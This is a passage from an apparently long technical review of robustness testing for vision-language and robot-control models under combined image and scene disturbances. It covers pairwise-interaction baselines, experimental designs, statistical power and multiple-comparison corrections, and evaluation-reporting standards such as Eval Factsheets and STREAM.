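Some of the supporting tables conflict with the main ones. The researchers count 95 of the 273 clean questions that at least one of the 14 models gets wrong. But the weakest model alone, with a clean accuracy of 64.2%, must get about 98 wrong.

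They also report that a damaged picture harms all 14 models more than no picture, but their accuracy figures don't support this. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 58.1% without the picture and 70.4% with the noisiest version, and nine of the 14 models do better with heavy noise than without a picture. The reported effect may come from a different condition, but the table doesn't identify one, so the claim is poor evidence that models would do better to ignore damaged pictures.

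## LIBERO-Plus and pairs of disturbances in robot control

Vision-language-action models, the kind used in the robot occlusion tests, receive new camera images after each short series of movements. An early mistake changes the images that follow, so results from image question answering may not carry over to robots.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models under seven disturbances, one at a time. They then tested one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, under pairs of disturbances and concluded that robustness cannot be broken down into separate parts.

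OpenVLA-OFT is a variant of OpenVLA, which combines two image encoders with the language model Llama 2. OpenVLA describes each movement of the arm and gripper with seven numbers, rounds each number to one of 256 values, and predicts these values one after another, as a language model predicts words. OpenVLA-OFT instead predicts unrounded numbers for several movements in a single step. It also uses a camera on the robot's wrist.

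### One disturbance at a time

OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.1% of the time in undisturbed LIBERO scenes. Moving the main camera lowers this to 59.7%, and changing the arm's starting position lowers it to 37.2%. New background textures lower the success rate by only 4.7 points. The wrist camera helps a great deal, as it did in the occlusion tests. When the main camera moves, a version of the model without the wrist camera succeeds only 16.8% of the time.

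Success remains at 81.5% when the instruction is reworded, but this is weak evidence of robustness. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, results on one of LIBERO's four task groups hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the model usually fetched the original one. It had apparently learned which movements go with which scene, so rewording or removing the instruction could have little effect on its success.

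Fei and colleagues also turned the single disturbances into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks with five difficulty levels. A task's level depends on how many of four reference models fail it. OpenVLA-OFT is one of the four, so its scores fall from level to level partly because of how the levels are defined. Newer models do better on the benchmark than OpenVLA-OFT, which averages 69.6%. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 79.5% without training on the benchmark's data, and *VLANeXt Family* (2026) reports a lead of 14.3 points over OpenVLA-OFT.

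### Fifteen pairs

Fei and colleagues left language out of the pairwise experiment because the model's scores on it are misleading. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of the other six disturbances and under each of their 15 pairs. Its success rates under single disturbances were 85.75% for background, 82.1% for lighting, 71.75% for object layout, 71.5% for image noise, 57.3% for camera position and 39.1% for the arm's starting position.

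Some of these rates differ from those in the main test by more than 5 points, partly because the pairwise experiment used narrower versions of some disturbances. Predictions for the pairs should therefore use the single-disturbance rates from the pairwise experiment.

The pairwise table omits the clean success rate, which every prediction except the worst-single baseline needs. The predictions below use 97.1%, the clean rate from the main test, because it reproduces the paper's chi-squared values.

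| Pair | Observed | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and noise | 51.1% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| Background and camera | 37.7% | 50.6% | 46.0% |
| Background and lighting | 67.1% | 72.5% | 70.8% |
| Background and layout | 57.0% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Lighting and camera | 39.7% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| Lighting and noise | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Layout and noise | 44.6% | 52.8% | 46.2% |
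| Layout and lighting | 57.2% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| Background and starting position | 30.0% | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Layout and camera | 36.0% | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| Camera and noise | 36.7% | 42.2% | 31.7% |
| Lighting and starting position | 29.7% | 33.1% | 24.1% |
| Noise and starting position | 22.2% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Layout and starting position | 24.4% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Camera and starting position | 19.1% | 23.1% | −0.7% |

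Changing the background lowers the success rate more when the camera has also moved. New background textures alone lower it from 97.1% to 85.75%, or about 11 points. With the camera moved, the same textures lower it from 57.3% to 37.7%, or almost 20 points. The model may rely on familiar surroundings to orient itself when the view shifts, although the experiment does not test this.

### What the compositionality gap measures

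Fei and colleagues summarise each pair with a number they call the compositionality gap. Here $s_{00}$ is the clean success rate, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ are the rates under each disturbance alone, $s_{11}$ is the rate under both, and $S$ is the sum of all four.

Imagine running equally many trials in each of the four conditions and keeping only the successful ones. The share of successes that had both disturbances is $s_{11}/S$. The share that had the first disturbance, with or without the second, is $(s_{10}+s_{11})/S$, and the share that had the second is $(s_{01}+s_{11})/S$. If the two disturbances were statistically independent among the successes, the first share would equal the product of the other two. The gap is the difference:

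$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2}$$

Putting both terms over $S^2$ and multiplying out the brackets cancels every term except two:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}$$

The gap is negative exactly when $s_{11}$ is below the multiplicative baseline, $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$. The pair of disturbances then does more harm than the multiplicative rule predicts, though another reasonable rule might predict as much harm or more.

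Suppose the four success rates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Their sum is 2.9, so the gap is (0.45 − 0.56) / 8.41, or about −0.013. This small gap corresponds to a large shortfall, since the joint success rate of 50% is 12.2 points below the multiplicative prediction of 62.2%. If the joint rate were 0.61, as in the earlier example of noise and occlusion, the gap would still be negative, at −0.0012, even though 61% is above the additive prediction of 60%.

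For background and camera, the calculation is

$$\Delta = \frac{0.971\times0.377 - 0.8575\times0.573}{2.7785^2} \approx -0.016$$

The gaps are hard to compare between pairs because $S$ changes. Camera and starting position have a gap of −0.0086, and success is 4.0 points below the multiplicative prediction. Background and layout have a smaller gap, −0.0064, but success is 6.4 points below the prediction. Reporting the observed and predicted success rates would be clearer.

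### Whether the sign survives

All 15 pairs fall below the multiplicative baseline. Fei and colleagues checked each pair with a chi-squared test, which compares the four success counts with the counts expected if the disturbances were independent among the successes. Twelve pairs had a p-value below 0.05, and the other three all involve lighting.

This test is overly cautious because it uses the number of successes but not failures. With both, all 15 pairs pass the 5% threshold if the runs are independent. But runs of the same task probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the real uncertainty larger. The evidence is strong for pairs such as background and camera, and weaker for layout and lighting.

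Only the first seven pairs in the table do worse than the additive baseline predicts, and the other eight do better. Using that baseline, someone would have reported a mixture of harsher and milder effects from the same 42,000 runs, instead of a consistent negative gap.

However, the additive rule is a poor choice for some of these pairs. Changing the starting position alone lowers the success rate by 58 points, which leaves little for a second disturbance to remove. For camera and starting position, the additive rule predicts a success rate below zero, so any result would look milder than predicted. Five of the eight reversals involve the starting position. Among the ten pairs without it, seven are harsher than additive and three are milder.

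The worst-single baseline gives the opposite impression, because the success rate under every pair is lower than under the more harmful of its two disturbances alone, by 18% to 51% in relative terms.

### Whether robustness can be decomposed

Fei and colleagues conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable" and that the negative gaps show entanglement in the model's internal representations. Success rates alone can't establish the second claim. Suppose a gripper can miss the centre of a bowl by up to 2 cm and still pick it up. If a moved camera causes an error of 1.2 cm and image noise causes another 1.2 cm in the same direction, the robot succeeds under either disturbance alone but fails when they are combined. The errors only add up, and the apparent interaction comes from the 2 cm cutoff. VLTest's margins worked in a similar way for image questions.

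The rates for pairs can still be approximated from the rates for single disturbances, with a correction. On average, the observed rate is about 85% of the multiplicative prediction, and multiplying each prediction by 0.85 brings all 15 within 6 points of the observed rate. This factor comes from the same 15 results, so it needs testing on other pairs and models before anyone relies on it.

In an earlier robot study, *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Xie, Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that researchers can study changes to a scene separately. They tested all 21 pairs of seven changes in simulation, such as new lighting, table textures and camera positions. In 16 pairs, success was within 6% of the rate under the harder change alone.

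Xie and colleagues used the worst-single baseline, but that choice does not explain the disagreement, because none of the 15 LIBERO-Plus pairs comes within 6% by that measure. A more likely reason is that they trained their simulated policies on scenes in which these factors already varied. With enough such scenes, each change alone did little harm, and the three baselines give similar predictions when single drops are small.

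Xie and colleagues also tested two pairs on a real robot, which succeeded 91.7% of the time in familiar scenes. A new table texture lowered success to 52.8%, and adding new distracting objects as well lowered it to 50.0%. For that pair, the multiplicative prediction is 46.4% and the additive prediction is 41.7%. Each rate appears to come from only 36 runs, so a single run changes the rate by 2.8 points, and the results are too imprecise to distinguish between the three baselines.

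### More models and larger combinations

*LIBERO-Plus* tested pairs of disturbances on a single model. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested six models, including OpenVLA-OFT, and kept a record of every run. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, has 400 combinations of a task and a starting state. It tests each one under six disturbances separately (camera, lighting, starting position, image quality, imprecise motors and reworded instructions), then under all six together with the same settings as in the separate tests. The disturbances have three levels of severity.

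An emergent failure is a case that succeeds under each of the six disturbances alone but fails under all six combined. A compensated success fails under at least one disturbance alone but succeeds under all six combined. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, 13.5% of cases are emergent failures and 13.75% are compensated successes. The two groups nearly cancel out, so the joint success rate is only 0.25 points above the share of cases that passed every single-disturbance test. Comparing only these two rates would not show that more than a quarter of cases fall into one of the two groups.

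Models also differ in whether their joint success rate is above or below the share of cases that passed every single-condition test. At the middle severity, VLA-JEPA's is 11 points below and SmolVLA's is 5.5 points above, although a repeat run did not clearly confirm the SmolVLA difference. Even under the mildest joint condition, VLA-JEPA fails 13% of cases, and three-quarters of those failures are emergent.

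Even OpenVLA-OFT does not show the negative gap found in LIBERO-Plus in every comparison. In LIBERO-Plus, the success rate under each pair of disturbances is below the plain product of the two individual rates. That product is itself lower than the multiplicative baseline because it isn't divided by the clean rate. In LIBERO-CTRL at the middle severity, the model's success rate under all six disturbances is above the plain product of the six individual rates. It could still be below the multiplicative baseline, which is about 18% higher than the plain product for six disturbances and a clean rate of 96.7%. The disturbances and their strengths also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a negative gap for pairs can't be assumed to hold for larger combinations without a test.

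Chance can also produce these changes. A model that succeeded at random in 90% of runs would pass all six single tests only 53% of the time, so it would have many "compensated successes" even if the disturbances had no effect. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests on the three models whose outputs are random and found similar rates of both kinds of change. These stable rates don't rule out chance, because a purely random model would also have them. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three, so random outputs should not explain its figures.

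Larger combinations can change which model looks best. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested 12 models under three combinations chosen because they severely harmed two of the models. The score measures how much of its clean performance a model keeps, with 100 meaning no loss. X-VLA scored highest, at 52.4, under the first combination, in which the motors were noisy and the arm started in a different position. It scored only 3.5 under the second, which combined motor noise with a resized target, a shifted image and a moved camera. GR00T 1.5 scored 17.6 under the second combination and led under the third with 7.7.

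X-VLA's first place also depends on measuring retention. Its clean success rate is 22.9%, compared with 57.0% for π0.5. Under the first combination, π0.5 has a retention score of 43.0, and multiplying each model's score by its clean rate implies that π0.5 still succeeds about twice as often as X-VLA.

Interactions are even harder to detect in tests that apply all disturbances at once. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) found that success fell by 30% to 50% under single disturbances and by more than 75% under several together. Four independent losses of 30% would produce a fall of 76%, so the larger figure is not evidence that the disturbances reinforce one another. The benchmark's successor, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), keeps an all-at-once condition.

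### Rain, blur and noise in drone videos

Tests of drone tracking, where a program follows a marked object through a video, had already used combined corruptions, though these trackers are not multimodal models. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced UAV-C in *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* and used it to test 12 trackers on 14 single corruptions and four combinations of rain, defocus blur and Gaussian noise. Trackers are scored by how well their box overlaps the object.

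The table gives the average loss as a percentage of the clean score. Alone, rain costs 3.3%, defocus 13.8% and noise 20.3%.

| Combination | Worst-single | Multiplicative | Additive | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, then defocus | 13.8% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| Rain, then noise | 20.3% | 22.9% | 23.6% | 39.1% |
| Defocus, then noise | 20.3% | 31.3% | 34.1% | 36.3% |
| Rain, defocus, then noise | 20.3% | 33.6% | 37.4% | 51.3% |

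Every combination does more harm than all three baselines predict, assuming that each corruption is as strong in a combination as it is alone. Rain and noise stand out because rain is almost harmless by itself but nearly doubles the loss when noise follows. All 12 trackers score 7 to 13 points below the additive prediction for this pair, so the result does not depend on one unusual tracker.

Liu and colleagues state the order of the corruptions and apply them as they would occur when a camera takes a picture, first rain in the scene, then blur in the lens, then noise in the sensor. They did not test the reverse order.

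The averages don't show that results for defocus and noise can differ in direction depending on the prediction rule. TCTrack scores 59.4 on clean videos, 48.8 with defocus, 39.2 with noise and 30.0 with both. The additive prediction is 28.6 and the multiplicative one is 32.2, so the combination is milder than the additive rule predicts but harsher than the multiplicative rule predicts.

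## Choosing combinations and sample sizes

LIBERO-Plus tested 15 pairs of disturbances, and UAV-C tested four combinations of corruptions. Both lists are short because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. *VLM-RobustBench* has 42 corruptions at three severities, or 126 single settings. The number of pairs of different corruptions, at every combination of severities, is

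$$\binom{42}{2}\times 3\times 3 = 861\times 9 = 7{,}749$$

At 869 questions each, these pairs would take about 6.7 million queries per model, compared with about 109,000 for the single settings. Testing each pair in both orders would double that number, and testing all sets of three would take about 270 million queries. *M$^3$-Test*, one of the larger combined tests, collected 661,500 answers per model. Testing the 861 pairs at only one severity would take more, about 748,000. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to run, and their choice determines what they can estimate.

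### Factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of a few stresses. Three stresses, each on or off, give eight conditions, or 6,952 queries at 869 questions per condition. The accuracies below are invented. The attack is fixed in advance, and the noise is added after it.

| Noise | Occlusion | Attack | Accuracy | In single-condition tests | In half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
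| off | off | off | 90% | yes | no |
| on | off | off | 80% | yes | yes |
| off | on | off | 70% | yes | yes |
| off | off | on | 40% | yes | yes |
| on | on | off | 61% | no | no |
| on | off | on | 50% | no | no |
| off | on | on | 30% | no | no |
| on | on | on | 35% | no | yes |

The full design measures every drop and every interaction, whereas the four single-condition tests give only the three individual drops. Noise lowers accuracy by 10 points on clean pictures but raises it by 10 on attacked ones, because it disrupts the attack. The additive baseline for noise plus attack is 30%, so the observed 50% is 20 points higher than the separate drops predict. With occlusion also present, this interaction shrinks to 14 points.

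A fractional factorial design tests only some of the conditions in the full table. The half fraction has four conditions. To estimate the effect of occlusion, a tester compares the two with occlusion (70% and 35%, mean 52.5%) with the two without it (80% and 40%, mean 60%). Occlusion appears to lower the mean by 7.5 points, but the average drop in the full table is 16 points.

The half fraction gives a biased estimate of occlusion's effect because noise and attack are either both present or both absent in its occluded conditions, while exactly one of them is present in the others. The estimate therefore includes half of the interaction between noise and attack, which averages 17 points. The other half of the table has the opposite bias and gives a loss of 24.5 points. Statisticians call this confounding, and NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* illustrates it with the same kind of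 three-factor design.

Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations makes it possible to separate more effects. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes an experiment that tests four factors in eight runs instead of 16. The average effect of each factor is not confounded with two-way interactions, but those interactions are confounded with each other in pairs. If the factors were noise, occlusion, attack and compression, a tester could not distinguish the noise–occlusion interaction from the attack–compression interaction. Such a design is useful for finding which stresses matter most, provided three-way interactions are small, but it can't establish whether a particular pair interacts.

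### Covering arrays

Software testers reduce the number of tests by using a covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once, or every triple in a stronger version. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) give the example of a program that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 possible configurations, but ten tests are enough to include every pair. For ten on/off options, 13 tests include every triple, while testing all combinations would take 1,024.

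The method suits software because a single failed test can reveal a bug, and most bugs need only a few settings to trigger them. In a NASA database application, a single setting triggered 67% of failures, and one or two settings triggered 93%. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs of settings may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

Covering arrays are less suitable for measuring accuracy because each pair may appear only once, alongside other changes that could have caused a failure. In an orthogonal array, which *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) uses to estimate effects, each combination appears equally often. The half fraction above meets this condition for pairs. The 13-test array can't meet it for triples because 13 tests can't be divided evenly among the eight possible on/off triples.

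A covering array for 42 corruptions would also produce unusable pictures. If each corruption could be off, low, mid or high, a few dozen tests could cover all 7,749 pairs of low, mid or high settings, but a typical test would put about 30 corruptions on one picture. With a limit of three corruptions per picture, each test would cover at most three pairs, so the array would need at least 2,583 tests.

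Wan and Wang compared covering arrays with other ways of ordering tests, using the complete results from *M$^3$-Test*. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly in every single-condition test but failed under at least one of the 400 combinations. The table shows the share of these questions that each method found within 25 queries per question.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
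| Random order | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from three other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays have four factors: the kind and strength of image damage, and the kind and strength of text damage. They include blur with typing errors, and strong blur with some text damage, but not necessarily strong blur with strong typing errors. If kind and strength were combined into one factor for images and one for text, covering every pair would require all 400 combinations. Readers therefore need a list of the factors to know what "pairwise coverage" guarantees.

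Testing only the strongest combinations also misses failures. Among the questions each model answered correctly under all 25 of them, Qwen2.5-VL failed 14% at some other strength and Qwen3-VL failed 11%. The learned order does better, but the results it learns from took between 327,000 and 420,000 queries to other models, so it saves money only when those results already exist.

### Predicting triples from pairs

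In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) test each change alone and every pair of changes, then predict accuracy for larger combinations. With three changes at five strengths each, this takes 91 tests. Testing every combination would take 216, or 916 if order matters. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the results from five image and text tasks. More than 90% of its predictions were within 10 points of the measured accuracy, although that figure includes the tests used for training. For combinations of all three changes at strength 3 or above, which were not in its training data, its error in average accuracy reached 10.9 points on one task.

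A random forest averages results from its training data, so it cannot predict that a triple will be worse than the worst single change or pair in that data. It may therefore miss the severe combinations that matter most. Arif and colleagues recommend measuring some triples when larger interactions are likely, and they exclude gradient-based attacks from the method.

They also propose a shortcut for changes that act independently, which is to multiply the accuracies under each change without dividing by clean accuracy. One of their models has a clean accuracy of 82.2%. Two harmless changes would each leave it at 82.2%, but the shortcut predicts 67.6% for both together. A test of independence based on that prediction could therefore indicate an interaction when neither change has any effect.

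### Sampling from conditions of use

A buyer may care less about any particular pair of conditions than about how often the model will be right in use. The most direct way to estimate this is to test it on a random sample of the pictures it will receive, with whatever damage they have. If those pictures have no answer key, testers can record their conditions and apply them to the images in benchmark questions. They have to copy whole combinations, because darkness, sensor noise and motion blur tend to occur together. Drawing each condition independently, at its own frequency, would make the combination too rare.

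With 869 independent draws, the standard error of the average accuracy is at most 1.7 points, however many combinations exist. But the average doesn't show which combination caused a failure, and a rare combination that affects one picture in 1,000 has a 42% chance of being absent from the sample. Drawing with equal probability from a list of corruptions, as *CLEAR* does with its random triples, estimates average accuracy over that list. It estimates accuracy in use only if the listed combinations are equally common in use.

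A search for the worst case, as in CARBEN, finds rare failures more efficiently. It gives an upper limit on worst-case accuracy but doesn't measure how often failures occur. Testers can combine these methods. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses covering arrays for settings with a few fixed values and searches for failures over continuous ones.

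### Why interactions need more data

The number of questions matters as much as the choice of combinations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. The standard error describes how much a score would typically vary from one sample to another. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions, it is

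$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A drop contains the sampling error of two accuracies. The interaction under the additive baseline contains that of four:

$$I = s_{11}-s_{10}-s_{01}+s_{00}$$

As before, $s_{11}$ is accuracy under both changes and $s_{00}$ is clean accuracy. With a separate sample for each condition and accuracies near 50%, the standard error of a drop is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one accuracy, and the standard error of an interaction is twice that of one accuracy. In percentage points, for the question counts of VLM-RobustBench and SCEVAL:

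| Quantity | 869 questions | 273 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one accuracy | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Standard error of a drop | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Standard error of an interaction | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Smallest interaction significant at the 5% level | 6.6 | 11.9 |

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, calculates how many questions a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a five-point drop requires about 1,570 questions in each of two conditions. Detecting a five-point interaction requires about 3,140 questions in each of four conditions, or four times as many answers in total. Interactions are often smaller than drops, and halving the effect size quadruples the number of questions needed.

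### Using the same questions in every condition

Most robustness benchmarks reuse their questions, which can make interactions much easier to detect. Some questions are easy and others hard in every condition, and those differences cancel when a tester compares answers to the same question. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for two models. For an interaction, the tester can calculate $I$ for each question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then use the spread of those values:

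$$SE_I = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the values } I_i}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the noise and occlusion example, the interaction is 61 − 80 − 70 + 90 = 1 point. Suppose that, in every 100 questions, the model answers three correctly with neither change but incorrectly with both. It also gets two of these wrong under each change alone, so each of the two has $I_i=+1$, because the additive rule counts its loss twice. It gets the third right under each change alone, so that question has $I_i=-1$. The other 97 questions have $I_i=0$.

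With 869 questions, the standard error is then 0.6 points, compared with 2.8 for separate samples. The 1-point interaction is still not quite significant. Detecting it reliably with separate samples would take about 55,000 questions per condition.

The gain depends on how consistently the model answers. If all four sets of answers are near 50% accuracy and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on 869 questions falls only from 3.4 to 2.4 points. Testers should also reuse the same damaged image in the single and combined tests, as Wan and Wang did, because a new random draw of noise adds variation.

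When a model samples its answers, its score varies between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must typically differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averages over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeated answers make each question's score more precise, but they do not count as extra questions because they provide no information about questions outside the benchmark.

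Questions about the same picture or passage also provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. The 1,500 questions in *M$^3$-Test* come from 1,065 images, so Wan and Wang resampled by image rather than by question when they calculated their intervals.

### Correcting for many comparisons

At a 5% significance threshold, one test in 20 gives a false alarm on average when there is no effect. If none of the 7,749 pairs interacted, a tester would still expect about 387 significant results. The problem also arises with far fewer comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs, and at least one difference appeared significant in 19% of the simulations. In a real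 comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterward.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 15 interactions measured on separate samples of 869 questions, it raises the smallest significant interaction from 6.6 to about 10 points. For all 7,749 interactions, the smallest is about 15 points. Choosing a few pairs in advance therefore saves queries and makes each test more sensitive. Holm's method gives the same protection and can detect somewhat more, because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

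Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than a broad search for candidate pairs requires. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. *evalci* offers Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, and applies them to every comparison made. Correcting only for the comparisons shown in the final table would understate the risk of false alarms.

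The worst pair of conditions in a large search will usually look worse than it is, because it ranked last partly by chance. Testers can check how bad the pair really is by running it again on new questions, along with its two single conditions and the clean condition.

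## Reporting frameworks and the EU robustness requirement

Readers can interpret a combined test only if they know which changes the testers applied, in what order, at what strength and to how many questions. Several frameworks now set out what an evaluation report should contain. None of those discussed here explicitly includes results under combined conditions, although a small addition to one of them, STREAM, would cover them. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to be robust, but it does not specify combined tests either.

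Government advice is the most general. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) tells evaluators to state the purpose of a test, document its metrics, data and protocol, specify the system's configuration, and report uncertainty and limitations. An evaluator could do all of this for a test that makes one change to each image without mentioning that real images often have several.

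### Two meanings of robustness in Eval Factsheets

In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta (2025) introduced a 27-question form for describing an evaluation. They looked at hundreds of existing evaluations of vision, language, speech, multimodal and reinforcement-learning systems and grouped the recurring features under five headings: context (who made the evaluation, when and why), scope (what it measures), structure (its data), method (how it works) and alignment (whether its results are reliable, valid and robust). Some questions are mandatory and others are optional.

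The word "robustness" has two meanings in this scheme. Under scope, it means that the model performs stably when inputs are disturbed, shifted or attacked. The alignment sense concerns the evaluation itself, and means that the score would stay about the same if the tester reworded the prompt, changed the random seed or used a different judge.

Most of the detail concerns the evaluation. To support validity, testers can describe expert reviews of the questions, pilot runs on systems already known to be good or bad, or agreement with an established benchmark. To support reliability, they can report repeated runs, agreement between judges, confidence intervals and significance tests with corrections. They can also describe controls against misleading results, such as pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. A separate field lists known limitations, such as scores changing by 5% when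 the prompt is formatted differently.

Much of this is useful for reporting tests on damaged images. The confidence intervals in SCEVAL would fit under reliability, and its check on whether people could still answer the damaged questions under validity. But the form has no field for the kind of corruption, its severity, the number of changes per input, their order or the limits on an attacker. Developers could include these details in the description of the protocol, which begins with how they select and preprocess inputs, but they would have to think of it themselves. An entry such as "robustness, images and text, multiple choice, automatic scoring" fits both *VLM-RobustBench*, which uses the same questions under every condition, and the multiple-choice part of R-Bench, which uses different questions for each kind of damage.

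The example factsheet for ImageNet could mislead readers because it lists extensive annotation procedures and several rounds of validation under "robustness measures". These help make the labels trustworthy, but they have no bearing on how well a classifier handles blurred photographs.

The same factsheet gives ImageNet's size as 14 million images, but its three listed parts total 1.35 million. The larger figure probably refers to the full collection, and the parts to the smaller set on which researchers usually test models. A fixed form makes this kind of mismatch easier to spot, but somebody still has to check the entries. Bordes and colleagues filled in the form themselves for three benchmarks. This shows that the form can describe quite different evaluations, but not that two people would fill it in the same way for the same benchmark.

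### What image tests could borrow from STREAM

AI developers publish system cards, also called model reports, which describe the safety tests they ran on a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological weapons, where the tests assess whether a model can provide enough information to help someone make one.

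The standard grew out of a checklist that one of its authors had already used on such reports. Three authors independently extended the checklist, merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also scored two published reports with a near-final version, which helped the authors find unclear wording.

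The August 2025 version has 28 criteria, which cover the threat, the test's construction and grading, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the baselines and the interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for also meeting all or most of the others. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. The points measure how well a report describes its tests, so a poor test can earn full marks if it is fully described.

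None of the criteria covers damaged images, but the one on alternative testing conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, could be applied to them almost unchanged. To meet its minimum, developers must either give results for major variations or state that they did not test any. For image damage, they would have to either report results for combined changes or state that they did not test them, which would take one sentence. *LIBERO-MOR* would meet the minimum, because Chen and colleagues state that they leave compound disturbances to future work. *Robust-R1* would not, because its description could refer to either a combined test or a set of single-condition tests.

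A version of the rule for images would also have to require the single-condition results, at the same settings as in the combination. STREAM's own sample answer shows why. In this invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra scaffolding (software that helps it work through a task), and 63.7% with the same scaffolding, a higher resource limit and the best of five answers. The last step adds 11.1 points but changes both the limit and the way of choosing answers, so readers can't tell which of them helped. Sui and colleagues made the same objection to mixed image damage.

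Other criteria also have natural counterparts:

| What STREAM covers | Counterpart for damaged images |
|---|---|
| Number of questions, and how testers chose any subset | Number of questions at each strength, and how many reviewers rejected as unanswerable |
| Effort spent on getting round safeguards | Steps, restarts and orders that an attack tried |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | The same, plus the number of random draws of each kind of damage |
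| Human scores, and differences between the human and AI tests | Human scores on the same damaged images |
| Scores that would rule a capability in or out | The lowest acceptable accuracy, fixed before the test |

Reporting how much effort testers put into an attack matters in both fields, because a weak attempt to get past a model's safeguards makes the model look less dangerous than it is, and a weak attack on its input images makes it look more robust than it is.

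The point system is less suited to reporting combined conditions. If they became a 29th criterion, a report that ignored them but met every other criterion would still score 28 out of 29, or 97%. Someone whose photographs are usually dark and blurred would have to check that criterion rather than the total.

### What developers reported in spring 2025

Three researchers who helped write STREAM later used it to score published model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests in these reports, two of the researchers scored independently, then all three settled the disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

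Of the 23 criteria in the summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. Among other things, all three reports lacked example questions, a full account of how testers prompted the model, and a concrete statement of what result would have disproved the report's conclusions. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria than these totals suggest. The most fully described test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

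One of their examples shows how much a small detail can matter. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, on which o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which a model must select every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The question sets also differed slightly, but the easier format probably hid a real difference between the models.

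The choice of images and damage strength can matter as much. In MMCBench, it changed which of two models ranked higher, so a reader who knew only the benchmark's name could not tell which ranking to expect.

Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so typical reporting was probably worse. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether the standard has changed reporting. The comparison also covers only chemical and biological tests, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their models on damaged images.

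Good results on ordinary pictures can't fill that gap, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's steep fall under defocus blur in CHART-NOISe illustrates.

### Forty-four requirements for a robustness audit

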